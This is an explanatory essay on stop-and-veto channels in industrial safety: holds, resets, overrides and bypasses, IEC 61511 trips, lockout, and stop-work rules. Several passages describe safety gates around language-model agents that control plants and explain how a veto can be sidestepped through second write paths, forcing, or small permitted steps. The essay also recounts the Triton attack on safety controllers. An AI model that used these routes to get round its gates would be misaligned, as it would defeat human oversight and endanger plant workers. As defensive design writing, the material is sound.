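# Stop-and-veto channels in safety-critical control: who may suspend an action and who may release it

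## The parts of a stop-and-veto channel

A stop-and-veto channel lets a person, a device or a computer program suspend an action on safety grounds, but only someone more senior or more independent may let the action proceed. Chemical plants, railways, nuclear power stations and factories all use them. Some channels consist of a button and a rule about who may restart the machine. Others consist of sensors and valves that work with nobody present. Researchers have also begun to build these channels around software that changes a plant's settings by itself.

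A batch chemical reactor can serve as an example. Operators fill it with one liquid and then feed in a second over several hours. The liquids react and give off heat, which cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries away. Faster feeding shortens the batch, but if the reaction makes heat faster than the jacket can remove it, the temperature climbs, which speeds up the reaction further, and the pressure may burst the vessel. One night the control software issues a command to raise the feed from 400 to 500 kilograms an hour. A second program checks the command against the available cooling, calculates that there is too little spare capacity, and holds the command. The feed stays at 400, and the shift supervisor has to decide whether the increase goes through.

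The suspension is a hold, and it stays in force until someone or something ends it. The program that imposed the hold is the safety agent, a role that a person or a pressure switch could also fill. The supervisor is the releasing authority, the party entitled to end the hold. A release is any act that ends the hold and lets the increase proceed.

*OperAItor* (2026) describes a large-language-model agent that can change a chemical plant's fresh-feed target. The agent cannot alter the plant's protection thresholds or disable its safety system, and its interface has a separate operation for requesting a reset. A check screens each command first, but a command that passes may still fail to help the plant or end in an automatic shutdown.

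### Normal control and the safety instrumented system

Two sets of equipment act on the reactor. Normal control keeps temperature, pressure and flow at their targets from minute to minute, and the software's proposal is a request to change one of those targets. A separate safety instrumented system moves the equipment to its safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers call this a trip. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2017), the system includes every device from the sensor to the final valve or switch. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) gives the example of a vessel rated for 5 bar. Normal control keeps it at 3 bar, an alarm alerts the operator at 3.5, the safety instrumented system closes a shut-off valve at 3.75, and a relief valve opens at 4. Suppose the batch reactor has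 a similar trip that closes the feed valve at 95 °C. The safety agent's hold comes much earlier, while the temperature is still normal.

### From trigger to record

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) divides any stop into four questions: what it can interrupt, who may use it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. A channel that includes a release also needs answers to these questions for resuming operation. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

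The trigger at the reactor is a calculation. The safety agent works out how much spare cooling would remain at the new rate and holds any increase that would leave less than 15 per cent. Tonight, with one of the two cooling pumps down, the increase would leave 8 per cent. A trigger can also be a gauge reading or an operator's unease. It differs from an alarm, which alerts people but leaves the action running. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room, and the staff attributed them to a familiar condensate problem. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers, as Perez recounts.

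The hold blocks only the increase. Feeding continues at 400 kilograms an hour, as do stirring and cooling. Designers have to choose carefully which commands the safety agent can hold, because holding a command to cut the feed or open the cooling valve wider could do harm.

The hold must also take effect before anything physical changes. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, separates an action into proposal, approval, command, attempted execution and physical change. An approved command can still be refused because it has not changed anything yet. The design in *From Detection to Action* (2026) uses that interval to check proposed corrections. One program simulates them, and another, working mostly by fixed rules, accepts or rejects them before any equipment moves.

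The state in which equipment waits while the supervisor thinks needs as much design as the stop. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process-plant standard, defined the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and added that some safe states last only as long as someone or something keeps controlling the process. The freight train that derailed and burned in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 had been parked on a slope for hours. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. Perez notes that the regulators' response dealt with how to secure a stopped train.

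A stop-and-veto channel also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. *From Detection to Action* describes a design with a time limit. If no safe plan emerges before it runs out, control passes to the plant's safety system. Victorian railways also had such a rule. Crews warned following trains with detonators, small charges clipped to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. At the reactor, an unanswered hold likewise stays in force. If it lapsed after ten minutes, a supervisor away from the desk would have consented without knowing it.

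Releasing a stop requires a test, and a condition works better than a date because the fault may still be there when the date arrives. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work every aircraft needed before flying again. At the reactor, the condition is at least 15 per cent spare cooling.

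The last part of the channel is the record. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a gate that admits or blocks a language model's settings for a simulated distillation column. The gate identifies the constraint at stake and logs the margin. A full record for the reactor would add who released the hold, when, and the stated reason. The next shift can verify a reason such as "second pump running, checked on site", but could learn from a time stamp alone only that someone pressed a button.

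### Reset, override and bypass

The feed can go up by three quite different acts, for which everyday speech has no settled names.

| Act | Definition | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | A release after the condition that caused the hold has cleared | The second pump is running again and spare cooling is above 15 per cent. The supervisor lets the increase through. |
| Override | A release while that condition is still present or still reported | The display still shows the pump down. The supervisor lets the increase through anyway. |
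| Bypass | Disabling the protective function in advance, so that it cannot raise a hold | A technician switched the cooling check off that afternoon to work on a flow meter. The increase meets no hold. |

An override can be justified. The pump may be running normally while its status sensor has failed, and the supervisor may have gone to check. With a bypass, however, there is no hold, so the supervisor may never learn that the software requested more feed.

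Trade sources do not distinguish these words consistently. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* lists "override" as another name for a bypass, along with "defeat", "force", "inhibit" and others, and the trade site Instrumentation Tools warns readers to expect the same variety of terms. In ABB's *SF_Override*, a software function for machine safety, an override lets equipment run while something still interrupts the light curtain that guards it, which agrees with the table. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) uses "safety override" in the opposite sense, for taking control from the software and giving it to a cautious fallback program or a human operator, which is closer to a hold than to a release.

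Hardware can contain the same confusion. In 1978 the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, learned that staff at Salem Unit 1 routinely vented the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. On some occasions they did so while a radiation monitor was still sending a signal to keep the vent valves shut. They bypassed the signal by pressing buttons marked "reset". This was an override by the definitions above, and it allowed six valves to open while the signal was still present. At other plants, the NRC recorded design faults that accidentally blocked safety signals, so that valves would have stayed open when they should have closed. The NRC's review criteria for such circuits required a visible announcement of every active override, and did not allow the override of one kind of signal, such as radiation, to block another, such as pressure.

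A bypass can be designed to end automatically. In NRC's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which covers a nuclear reactor design, operators may manually block certain safety signals during start-up and cooldown while the pressure is below a set point. The block lifts once the pressure rises above that point.

### False holds and false releases

A false hold is a hold on a safe action. If the second pump is running and only its sensor has failed, the safety agent has held a harmless feed increase. A false release is the release of an unsafe action, as when the supervisor blames the sensor and allows the increase but the pump is down. If nobody held an unsafe increase, the failure was in the trigger, not the releasing authority.

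Both errors are hard to count. When a hold stands, the increase never happens, so nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. If the supervisor releases an unsafe increase, the batch may still finish without trouble because cold weather made the cooling water colder, and the decision will look sound in the log.

IEC gave "spurious trip failure" and "false trip failure" as other names for a "safe failure", meaning one that does not leave the safety system itself in a hazardous state or unable to work. The standard's use of "safe" can mislead because the definition does not cover whether the trip was good for the plant.

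False holds can also come from where people set the limits. In one series of Rosenthal's tests, the gate intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the column's operating target lay on a safety limit. With the target there, even good control triggers interventions. Some of the 534 contained bad control and so were not false holds, but moving the target or the limit would have removed the cause of most interventions without changing the gate.

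### Many may stop, few may release

The reactor's channel is deliberately asymmetric. The safety agent, the operator at the panel, or a technician who hears a pump knocking can each hold the increase, but only the supervisor can release it. The railway rules of 1898 similarly gave many people the power to stop a train, by requiring drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators on duty.

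The main reason is that a false release is harder to correct than a false hold. With 2,000 kilograms still to feed, a false hold that lasts the night makes the batch an hour late, and the supervisor can correct it at any point. A false release may be impossible to correct after a few minutes. Releasing also requires more knowledge, because one sign of danger is enough to justify a hold, while a release requires someone to have checked everything that could still be wrong. Finally, whoever proposed the action, or gains from it, is a poor judge of whether it should go ahead.

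Wrong stops often cause only short delays. Perez cites a British train operator, Greater Anglia, that counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018 and a little over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. But even when everyone has the power to stop a machine, it's possible that no one will use it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

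The argument that a wrong stop does less harm than a wrong start assumes that the stopped state is safe, but some processes are dangerous to stop abruptly. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and Perez points out that a sudden halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release it was meant to prevent. If someone cuts the power to the batch reactor, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling pumps, and the liquid in the vessel keeps reacting with little cooling. The rules therefore have to specify which kind of stop each person may order. Anyone on shift can safely hold a feed increase, but shutting down the whole reactor is work for trained operators who follow a written sequence, and a wrong stop there may do as much harm as a wrong start.

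### A veto covers only its own path

A veto is the power to refuse an action at a point the action must pass through. The safety agent has a veto over feed increases only if every increase has to go through it. If the operator at the panel can type 500 directly into the feed controller, the reactor will get 500 kilograms an hour even though the hold is still in force and still appears in the log.

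Real plants have such second routes for good reasons. In the air-drying plant described in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), every command from a language-model agent goes through a single write path. Fixed code on that path checks whether the agent may change that setting, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has changed the plant recently. It also limits the size of each step and the total change over time, so that the agent cannot reach a forbidden value by small permitted steps. The plant's operators make their own changes outside this path, through the supervisory software or a web page, because the checks are meant to constrain only the agent.

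Wu and colleagues point out that a refusal prevents an action through the path where the refusal happens, but does not show that the action did not occur by another path. Other paths include maintenance interfaces, software updates and privileged commands, which workflow diagrams tend to omit. Formal models make this point precise by identifying which combinations of parties could bring about the action. The problem is harder with software that runs in several places because, as Perez observes, stopping an activity at one site may leave it running at another.

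The trip at 95 °C covers more cases than the safety agent's hold because it responds to the temperature in the vessel, not to a command. It closes the feed valve whether the software or an operator at the keyboard ordered the extra feed. But it too acts at only one point, so if someone has left open a hand-operated line around the feed valve, liquid will keep flowing into the vessel after the valve closes.

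## Trips, resets and bypasses in process plants

The reactor has a second trip, which acts on pressure. Suppose the vessel normally runs at 2 bar, an alarm sounds at 3 bar, the trip closes the feed valve at 4 bar, and a relief valve opens at 5 bar. One night, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The pressure passes 3 bar while the operator is busy with another alarm, and at 02:14 the pressure reaches 4 bar.

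The 2003 IEC guidance places a trip limit between the normal operating range and the value at which the hazard begins, with an allowance for measurement error and equipment response time. At this reactor, most of the allowance is for liquid already in the vessel, which keeps reacting after the feed stops.

### From sensor to closed valve

The trip uses three pressure transmitters, and normal control uses a separate fourth. At 02:14 transmitters A and C read 4.0 bar. Transmitter B reads only 2.9 bar and lags behind the real pressure because residue has partly blocked the narrow pipe connecting it to the vessel. The alarm that distracted the operator warned that the three readings disagreed. A small computer, the logic solver, trips when at least two of the three readings have reached the limit, as A and C have.

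With a single transmitter, a blockage like B's could have prevented the trip. With two transmitters, either of which could trip the feed, one blocked pipe would not prevent the trip, but one transmitter reading falsely high would stop the batch unnecessarily. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one fault of either kind. IEC rates both the two- and three-transmitter arrangements as able to act despite one dangerous fault, so the third transmitter mainly reduces false trips.

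The logic solver trips the feed valve by cutting the current to a solenoid, a small electric valve that supplies it with compressed air. This air holds the feed valve open against a spring. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the feed valve within seconds. A broken cable or a burst air line would also close it, which is why engineers commonly design trips to work by removing power.

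IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, does not require safety devices to trip when they lose power. Its 2003 edition leaves the choice to each plant's safety specification. If a device needs power to reach its safe state, the standard requires the plant to monitor the circuit for breaks, provide back-up power such as batteries, and detect any loss of power. A designer might accept these extra requirements where an unwanted trip is itself dangerous, as with a system that floods a room with extinguishing gas.

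### Why the valve stays shut

By 02:25 the cooling has caught up and the pressure is back to 3.4 bar. No reading is above the limit, but the feed valve stays shut because the logic solver has latched the trip. The solver stores a single value that the trip switches on and only a reset switches off. While that value is on, the solenoid gets no current.

Without the latch, the valve would reopen as soon as the pressure fell below 4 bar, and feed would resume at the old rate into a vessel with the same cooling problem. The pressure would rise again, and the valve would keep opening and closing while unreacted liquid built up.

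A reading can also return to normal because of the trip itself. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, gives the example of a fired heater. High fuel-gas pressure closes the fuel valves, which lowers the pressure downstream. If that drop reopened the valves, gas would flow into a hot heater with no flame.

The second edition's rule, as Marszal reads it out, is that after a trip "the process shall remain in the safe state until a reset has been initiated", unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise. The clause leaves open whether a person must initiate the reset, who may do so, whether the pressure must be back to normal, and whether anyone must give a reason. Under IEC's stricter 2003 guidance, restarting should normally be possible only after a manual action by the operator.

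The machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1 is stricter. Under its clause *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a manual reset needs a separate device and a deliberate action, works only if every safety function is operative, and must not start any motion by itself. According to PLCnext's documentation for industrial controller software, the standard also specifies that the reset signal acts at its falling edge. The reset therefore happens when the operator releases the button, so a button wedged down does not trigger a reset.

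If the reactor's designers adopted these rules, the reset button would work only when the pressure was below 3.5 bar, and pressing it would only allow the operator to open the feed valve with a second command. Like the vent-valve buttons at Salem, a button that cleared the latch at 4.2 bar would perform an override, whatever its label.

Plants also differ over where to put the reset button. Some put it in the control room, while others fit the solenoid with a latching handle, so that somebody has to walk to the valve and can look at the equipment before restarting it. Kenexis describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and points to cases where an automatic reset is less hazardous. The exception in the clause allows automatic resets in such cases, but the plant has to write the choice into its specification.

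### What else the standard requires

IEC first published IEC 61511 in 2003, released a second edition in 2016 and amended that edition in 2017. The standard records what an international committee agreed plants should build and do. IEC does not certify plants, and the standard's clauses are not evidence of how many plants follow them or how many accidents they prevent.

The requirements below are those of the 2003 edition, whose wording the second edition may have altered.

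| Matter | Requirement | Common practice, not required |
|---|---|---|
| Manual shutdown | People must have a manual way to operate the trip's valves or switches, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the logic solver. The plant's specification may direct otherwise. | A covered button in the control room and another near the equipment |
| Independence from normal control | Unless normal control also meets the standard, it must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. | Separate sensors, valves, logic solvers and wiring |
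| Operator access | The operator's screens must not allow changes to the safety program. They must show any status information that is critical to the protection, which may include active bypasses. | Read-only safety readings on the ordinary control screens |
| Bypass switches | A key lock or password must protect them, and the design must minimise the need for a bypass while the plant is running. | One key that enables a whole group of switches |
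| Bypass warning | An alarm, an operating procedure or both must alert the operator to any bypass. | An alarm that repeats every shift |

An example in IEC guidance shows why a trip should be independent of normal control. A tank has one level sensor, used for both normal control and the high-level trip. If the sensor fails and reads low, normal control opens the inlet valve and the tank fills. The trip does not act because it relies on the same low reading, so a single fault both creates the danger and disables the protection against it.

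The standard allows the safety system to send its readings to normal control, and the two may share a device if analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. According to the guidance, though, a shared sensor or valve rarely meets even the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a trip must work. At the reactor, separation also prevents the software that proposes feed increases from changing the 4-bar limit.

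The manual shutdown button is there in case the logic solver fails. However, if a reactor can stop safely only in an orderly sequence, the guidance allows designers to route the button through the logic solver, provided the team that assessed the hazards agrees. The guidance also warns against rows of identical shutdown buttons, since an operator under stress may stop the wrong equipment.

### Start-up overrides

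Some trips would make it impossible to start the plant. Suppose a low-flow trip closes the reactor's feed valve when the flow drops below 50 kilograms an hour, to prevent the vessel's contents from running back into the feed tank. Before feeding begins, the valve is shut and the flow is zero, so the trip keeps the valve shut and feeding cannot start.

A start-up override solves this. When the operator presses the start button, the logic solver ignores the low-flow reading for 30 seconds. The valve opens, the flow passes 50, and the override ends. If the flow is still too low after 30 seconds, the override expires and the trip closes the valve. The high-pressure trip stays active throughout. Strictly, pressing the button is an override, and the 30 seconds that follow are a bypass.

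The timer limits how long the low-flow trip stays disabled if start-up goes wrong. Without it, the override would end only when the flow passed 50, much as the AP1000's start-up block lifts at a set pressure. A blocked line would then leave the reactor without low-flow protection for as long as the flow stayed low.

Designers also have to prevent operators from renewing the override indefinitely. If each press of the start button disabled the trip for another 30 seconds, an operator could keep it disabled all night by pressing the button twice a minute. One remedy is to accept a new start only after the valve has closed fully and a few minutes have passed.

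Timers and waiting periods come from engineering practice. The 2003 edition of the IEC standard requires only that the plant's specification state how people or equipment will clear each override or bypass, and that the plant confirm during safety system validation that start-up overrides work correctly.

### A faulty transmitter, from request to return to service

The day shift has to explain the trip the next morning. The log shows transmitter B lagging far behind A and C. IEC requires plants to analyse any difference between the safety system's expected and actual behaviour, and to monitor what caused each trip. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* states that the second edition of IEC 61511 also requires plants to plan how they will respond to faults that diagnostics or inspections reveal.

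The supervisor wants to finish the batch while a technician clears B's blocked pipe, so the technician requests a maintenance override on B. Despite its name, the override is a bypass, because it takes B out of the vote in advance. Pressure that the technician applies while testing B then won't count towards a trip.

The standard lets a plant keep running with a faulty device under certain conditions. If the remaining devices can still perform the trip, the 2003 edition allows operation to continue for the repair time that engineers assumed when they calculated the trip's reliability. If the repair takes longer, the plant must take a specified action, such as shutting down the part of the process that relies on the device. If the trip depends wholly on the faulty device, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the safety system did before the fault. The second edition,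 as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, permits operation with a device in bypass only after a hazard analysis that covers compensating measures.

At nine o'clock the reviewers compare the request with the other bypasses in force and the day's planned work. One cooling pump is still down, so they rule out any feed increase until B is back in service. Operations, the instrument engineers and the plant manager each approve the request.

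Two people then apply the bypass. The shift supervisor turns an enabling key in the control room, which by itself bypasses nothing. The operator selects transmitter B on a screen and confirms the choice. The logic solver accepts only one bypass in this group of three, which prevents a second technician, working from a different request, from later bypassing transmitter A as well. An alarm appears on the operator's screen and stays there.

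The designers must also have decided how the other two transmitters vote while B is out. The trip can require both A and C to reach the limit, or only one of them. This reactor uses the second design, so bypassing B makes the trip more reliable. While B was still voting with a blocked pipe, it might never have reached 4 bar, so the trip depended on both A and C working. With B bypassed, only one of them has to work, but a single false reading can now stop the batch.

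The plant next needs compensating measures, which a new clause requires whenever a plant bypasses the safety system for repair or testing (quoted in Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*). Kenexis advises looking first for another device that does the same job, and here transmitters A and C are still in service. If B had been the only transmitter, a person would have had to take over its job. Marszal lists what that person needs to know: which measurement to watch, at what value to act, and what to do.

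He then asks whether anyone could do it in the time available. If the pressure in this reactor can rise by half a bar a minute, four minutes pass between the alarm at 3 bar and the opening of the relief valve at 5 bar. An operator at the panel with a hand near the shutdown button can act in that time, but a technician who must first notice a gauge and then climb down to a hand valve may not.

The second edition also requires a maximum time in bypass, because the added risk grows with every hour, but it lets each plant set the limit. The plant should base it on the repair time used in the reliability calculation. Kenexis attributes one common limit, 72 hours, to staffing, since it allows a device that fails at half past five on a Friday to wait for the day shift on Monday. Other engineers assume eight hours. Derbyshire considers that figure often too optimistic and says a bypass can stay in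 place for a considerable time as a result. He links this problem to another new clause, which requires plants to identify spare parts and keep them available.

The reviewers give this repair until 18:00. A start-up override can safely expire automatically because the equipment should be working normally by then. If B's bypass expired automatically while the transmitter was still disconnected for repair, the logic solver would include a disconnected instrument in the vote. At the reactor, an alarm therefore sounds at 18:00 instead, and the supervisor has to obtain an extension or stop the feed.

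By 14:00 the technician has cleared the pipe. A repair alone does not show that the trip works, and Derbyshire notes that the second edition now requires a test after repair. The technician applies pressure to B and checks that the logic solver registers it at 4.0 bar. He then reconnects B to the vessel, opens its isolation valve and compares its reading with those of A and C. The operator removes the bypass only when all three agree. If the bypass had been removed first, B would have rejoined the vote while still cut off from the vessel, and no alarm would have warned anyone. Some accidents that investigators have traced to bypasses began after the work was finished. At 14:30 the alarm clears and the supervisor takes back the key.

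### The bypass form

Each of these decisions is recorded on a form. IEC 61511 does not prescribe a layout, so the fields below combine the checks Kenexis recommends with the steps of the repair.

| Field | Entry for transmitter B | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Device and function | Pressure transmitter B, high-pressure trip | Reviewers of later requests can find out which protection is already out |
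| Reason | Reads 1.1 bar low at trip, connecting pipe probably blocked | The technician can check that the repair dealt with this fault, and engineers can spot faults that recur |
| Risk check | A and C working, one cooling pump down | The next shift knows which conditions must stay true |
| Compensating measures | No feed increase, operator watches A and C | Supervisors can hand the duties over by name, and auditors can verify them |
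| Start and latest end | 10:00 to 18:00 | The end time sets the alarm, and the hours show whether the reliability calculation still holds |
| Approvals | Operations, instruments, management | Staff know whom to ask for an extension |
| Test and restoration | Registered at 4.0 bar, agrees with A and C, valve open | The result is evidence that the trip works again |
| Closure | Bypass off at 14:30, key returned | Anything without an entry here is still in bypass |

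The reason given for a bypass request lets a reviewer judge whether to refuse it. "Pipe probably blocked" describes a fault that somebody can repair and test, but "keeps tripping" may describe a trip that is working correctly, so the reviewer should ask about the pressure before approving anything. Recorded reasons also reveal patterns that a list of dates and device numbers would not. For example, if a pipe blocks three times in one year, that suggests moving or heating it. Controlled trials would be needed to show whether having to write a reason also makes people less likely to request a bypass.

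The standard requires reasons in fewer cases than the form suggests. The 2003 IEC edition requires a plant to record the reason for every modification to the safety system, the hazards it may affect and the approvals. It does not state that a short bypass counts as a modification. Marszal recommends treating a bypass as a temporary change, which would require the same paperwork. His recommendation rests on long experience, but Kenexis sells software for managing such changes and offers no figures on whether plants that work this way have fewer accidents. In Kenexis's episode on restart requirements, he also argues against burying authorisations in the instrument group's documents, because operators on the night shift need to know what is in bypass and the instrument group works days.

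Companies likewise arrange the approvals themselves. IEC specifies what a plant must achieve but leaves the plant's planning and national regulations to determine who is responsible for it.

### Write access and the Triton malware

The 4-bar limit, the vote, the latch and the bypass alarm are all part of the logic solver's program. Someone who can rewrite that program can remove the trip without turning a key, filling in a form or setting off an alarm.

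Engineers have a milder form of this power, called forcing. From the engineering workstation, where they program the logic solver, they can fix a value so that the program ignores the real one. Kenexis gives the example of fixing the result of a two-out-of-three vote so that the plant never shuts down. Marszal reads the second edition as ruling out forcing in the safety program and in operating procedures, and allowing it for maintenance only under written procedures and access security. Forcing would have been a poor way to repair transmitter B. With its reading fixed at 2 bar, B would have stayed in the vote as an apparently sound instrument, and the trip would again have needed both A and C.

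The 2003 edition from IEC limits write access. The engineering workstation must not also serve as the operator's screen, its programming functions need access security, and a plant may have to disconnect it during normal operation. Sensors that engineers can adjust remotely need write protection, unless a safety review allows otherwise. Another clause covers general-purpose controllers that engineers have configured for safety duty at the second integrity level, based on the controllers' past use. The assessment must show, among other things, that such a controller uses no artificial intelligence and does not reconfigure itself while running.

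In 2017 attackers exploited this kind of access at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and used malware to try to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, which were Schneider Electric's Triconex model. These controllers have a physical key switch that can block programming, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, named the malware Triton and published its account in December 2017.

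The plant's owner discovered the attack while investigating a trip. Each controller runs the same program on several processors and checks that they agree. During the attack a check failed, some controllers went to their safe state, and the process shut down. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. If their code had loaded cleanly, the plant could have kept running with trips that no longer worked.

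The second edition had made a security risk assessment compulsory the year before. Derbyshire welcomed the change but found it incomplete, because the standard required plants to identify threats without adding requirements for engineering and maintaining the defences. The key switch in Saudi Arabia was a failure of maintenance, since the plant had the defence but nobody had kept it in use.

Two of the reactor's protections work no matter how someone rewrites the program: the relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure reaches 5 bar, and the emergency stop button, if its wires run directly to the solenoid's power supply. If the wires run to the logic solver instead, as the guidance allows for a sequenced shutdown, the program determines whether pressing the button has any effect.

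## Who may stop and who may release under safety rules

IEC 61511 leaves each plant to decide who may reset a trip. For some kinds of hazardous work, regulators and operating organisations have written that decision into rules. The six rules compared here cover offshore oil and gas, refineries in California, machinery under repair, nuclear reactors in the United States, British trains and NASA's missions.

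Like the clauses of IEC 61511, these rules are evidence only of what their writers intended. A regulation can give a deckhand the power to stop a crane, but finding out whether deckhands use that power would require watching the deck, counting the stops or investigating an accident.

### Offshore platforms and refineries

The US offshore rule lets anyone stop work but only one person allow it to resume. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) enforces the rule on companies that work on the outer continental shelf. The current text, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, requires each company to grant all personnel, including contractors, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is an imminent risk or danger. A danger qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or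 significant environmental harm, so a worker who stops a job on reasonable grounds uses the power properly even if the danger turns out not to exist.

Anyone who receives an order to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must then ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way, because some processes are dangerous to halt abruptly. A cook, for example, may order a stop but does not decide how to carry it out, such as which valve to close first.

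Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". The regulation defines this authority as the power to make final decisions about activities and operations on the facility. Everyone on board must know who holds it at any moment, including when it passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is attached to a platform, the company must name one person with authority over both. Otherwise the rig's manager could restart work that somebody on the platform had stopped.

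The person who may release a stop offshore is senior but not necessarily independent, because the same person makes the final decisions about the operation that the stop interrupted. The regulation does not require this person to inspect the site, consult a specialist or get the agreement of whoever stopped the work.

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* gives every employee, including contractors' employees, the authority to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Every employee may also recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. Only that operator, who must have completed the required training, has the authority "to partially or completely shut-down an operation or process".

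A contractor who smells gas can therefore walk away from the job but cannot order the unit to stop. The Californian operator needs less cause than an offshore worker, because a "process safety hazard" is enough even if it is not imminent. The term means a hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm. The rule also requires written procedures that assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so that shutdown is safe and timely.

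The rule sets conditions for a restart but does not specify who may order it. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the refinery must carry out a pre-start-up safety review before it puts hazardous material back into the process. The review must confirm that repairs meet the design specifications, that the equipment is operable and that effective procedures are in place. An operating employee who currently works in the unit must take part.

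These powers date from 2017. Five years earlier, a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond had endangered 19 workers and led about 15,000 residents to seek medical attention. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), the oil industry's association sued over the rule in 2019, and in 2024 the regulators settled by agreeing to propose amendments. The committee lists no agreed change to the stop-work powers, but one change would have affected restarts. An employer that had given notice of a safety activity, such as a pre-start-up review, could have gone ahead with it even if the workers' chosen representative did not take part.

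The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *September 2026 Agenda* (2026) listed the amendments for adoption, but the board unanimously rejected them, according to a labour newspaper report, *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* (Gruenberg, 2026). The 2017 text therefore stands. A separate bill would have put the stop-work powers into statute, where the board could not have amended them. The oil association argued that the bill would override the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026). The bill went to the inactive file on 31 August (CalMatters, *SB 966*, 2026).

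### Releases that do not depend on rank

Before replacing a bearing in the batch reactor's second cooling pump, a technician switches off the pump's circuit breaker, padlocks it in the off position, and verifies that the pump has no power. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires this procedure, called lockout, for servicing in general industry where a machine that starts unexpectedly could injure someone. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* allows only the employees doing the work to apply the locks, and each lock must identify its owner. Pressing a stop button is not enough, because the standard does not count push buttons as energy-isolating devices.

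The shift supervisor now wants the pump back in service so that the feed can go up. The supervisor and the plant manager both outrank the technician, but neither may remove the padlock while the technician is on site. OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout* explains that "the employee who applied the device" must remove each lock. The technician has the authority both to stop the pump and to release it because the technician is the one working on it and could be injured if it started.

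Even the technician may unlock the breaker only after someone has inspected the work area and made sure that the tools are out, the machine is intact, and everyone is clear. Once the lock is off, someone must tell the people who work with the pump before anyone starts it.

When a technician goes home with the key, the employer may direct someone else to remove the lock, provided that it has already written a procedure and trained people in it. The employer must verify that the technician is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact the technician, and ensure that the technician knows about the removal before resuming work. The last step protects a technician who returns believing the breaker is still locked and reaches into the pump. Under guidance reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, using a master key is equivalent to removal by the lock's owner only if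 the employer follows the same procedure.

Workers hang a warning tag on switches and valves that cannot take a lock. A lock is close to a hard stop, because OSHA requires locks that nobody can remove without excessive force or tools such as bolt cutters. A tag is a soft stop, because anyone can tear it off even though removing it requires authorisation from the person responsible for it. Employers must teach their staff that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

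On British railways, the power to release a stopped train belongs to the signaller, who has more information about the line than the driver. The Train Protection and Warning System applies a train's brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Under the industry's Rule Book, the driver must then contact the signaller before driving on. The driver can see the cab display and a stretch of track, while the signaller knows which routes are set and where the other trains are, and so can find out whether the line ahead is free.

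The brake equipment does not enforce this call. A driver can usually reset the brake from the cab after about a minute, so the signaller's veto depends on the driver phoning first, and accident investigators have described drivers who reset the brake and carried on. By contrast, the technician with the authority to remove a padlock also carries its key.

### Going ahead while the danger remains

The licence of an American nuclear power plant includes technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run and what equipment must be working. These limits apply without anyone having to raise a hold. In an emergency, though, obeying a limit could make matters worse if, for example, it forbade the operators to use a pump in the way needed to keep the reactor core cool.

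Paragraph (x) of the NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50.54 allows a nuclear plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. Senior operators hold an NRC licence to direct the work of the reactor's operators, so the decision can be made in the control room at any hour. The plant does not need the NRC's permission first, but if it departs from its technical specifications, it must notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, and send a written report within 60 days.

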